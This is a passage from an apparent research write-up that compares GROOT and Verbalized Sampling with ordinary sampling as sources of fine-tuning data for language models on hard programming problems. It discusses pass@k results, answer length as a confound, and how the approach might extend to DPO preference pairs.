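| Ordinary sampling | 4 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary sampling | 64 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary sampling, temperature 1.5 | 64 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| GROOT | 4 | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| GROOT, incorrect solutions only | 4 | 1.1% | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 4 | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Verbalized Sampling, incorrect solutions only | 4 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

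The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. GROOT supplied 220 correct solutions and Verbalized Sampling 194, while ordinary sampling with 64 attempts supplied 749. The planning call adds about a quarter to the compute needed for four attempts, far less than the 16-fold increase from four attempts to 64.

A second model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, showed the same pattern. Its pass@8 rose from 2.0% to 6.4% with GROOT and 8.2% with Verbalized Sampling, compared with at most 3.9% with ordinary sampling. The advantage also appeared outside programming, when Qwen3-4B planned the next passage of a novel. At least one of 32 plans made the real text clearly easier to predict for 2.0% of passages with the starting model, 2.1% after training on ordinary samples and 4.1% after Verbalized Sampling.

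It is less clear that variety caused the gains. Gurung and colleagues infer variety from results such as pass@k and don't count the different approaches in the trained models' answers. Pass@8 can rise because each attempt is more likely to succeed, and on the hard problems pass@1 also rose several-fold. The complete benchmarks give better evidence, because pass@1 fell slightly with GROOT, from 21.8% to 20.6%, while pass@64 rose from 34.3% to 40.9%. A model that does no better on a single attempt but solves more problems in 64 must be spreading its attempts more widely.

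Answer length is another possible explanation. The share of answers to the training problems cut off by an 8,000-token limit rose from 3.4% for the starting model to 28% after training with GROOT and 33% after training with Verbalized Sampling. It was 3.2% after training on ordinary samples. Longer reasoning may help on hard problems whatever the approach, which would also explain why incorrect solutions were nearly as useful as correct ones.

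Training on ordinary samples from a larger teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, also made the answers longer, with 18% cut off at 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the model trained on these samples reached a pass@8 of 4.5% on the hard problems, against 9.3% for GROOT and 10.6% for Verbalized Sampling. Longer answers therefore probably explain some of the gain, but not all of it. Settling the question would require a comparison with ordinary solutions as long as the varied ones.

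GROOT's advantage didn't always last through reinforcement learning. Afterward, Qwen3-4B still had a higher pass@64 on the hard problems if it had started from GROOT's data (18.0%, against 10.9% with ordinary samples), but Nemotron had a lower one (31.0%, against 33.3%).

### From imitation to preference pairs

GROOT should increase the supply of pairs on hard problems, where correct answers are missing. It found a correct solution to almost four times as many problems as ordinary sampling, and most of those problems also had failed attempts that could serve as rejected answers. No one has tested whether DPO on such pairs would preserve the variety.

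The most surprising result is the hardest to carry over to preference training. In SFT, the model learns an approach worth trying from an incorrect solution, but in a preference pair that solution would normally be the rejected answer, and training would make it less probable. If a good plan failed because of a small bug, DPO might discourage the plan along with the bug.

Developers could reduce this risk by pairing a correct and an incorrect solution that follow the same approach, so that the two differ in execution. They could use one pair for each approach that has at least one success. On very hard problems, they would need many attempts per approach to find both a correct and an incorrect solution.

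Removing the hint from the prompt for training could also cause trouble, because a solution the model wrote with the hint may be quite improbable without it. SFT would raise the solution's probability anyway, but DPO might let it fall, so DPO might need an extra SFT term like the one Pang and colleagues use.

A fair test would train two copies of the same model with DPO, one on pairs from ordinary sampling and one on pairs from GROOT, using the same problems, the same number of pairs and answers of similar length. Training a third copy with SFT on only the chosen answers would show whether the rejected ones add anything. The DDO experiments give some reason to expect that they would. On the two games, imitating only the successful branches gave a success rate of 64% and coverage of 0.44, compared with 96% and 0.50 for DDO, which also learned from the failures.

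The test would also have to run for several rounds and count the approaches directly. GROOT can only sample approaches that the current model generates, and preference training may reduce their number. Or the model could keep producing four branches on request while its solutions all gradually revert to the same method, much as Dierking and colleagues' models became less reliable at taking a disfavoured viewpoint.
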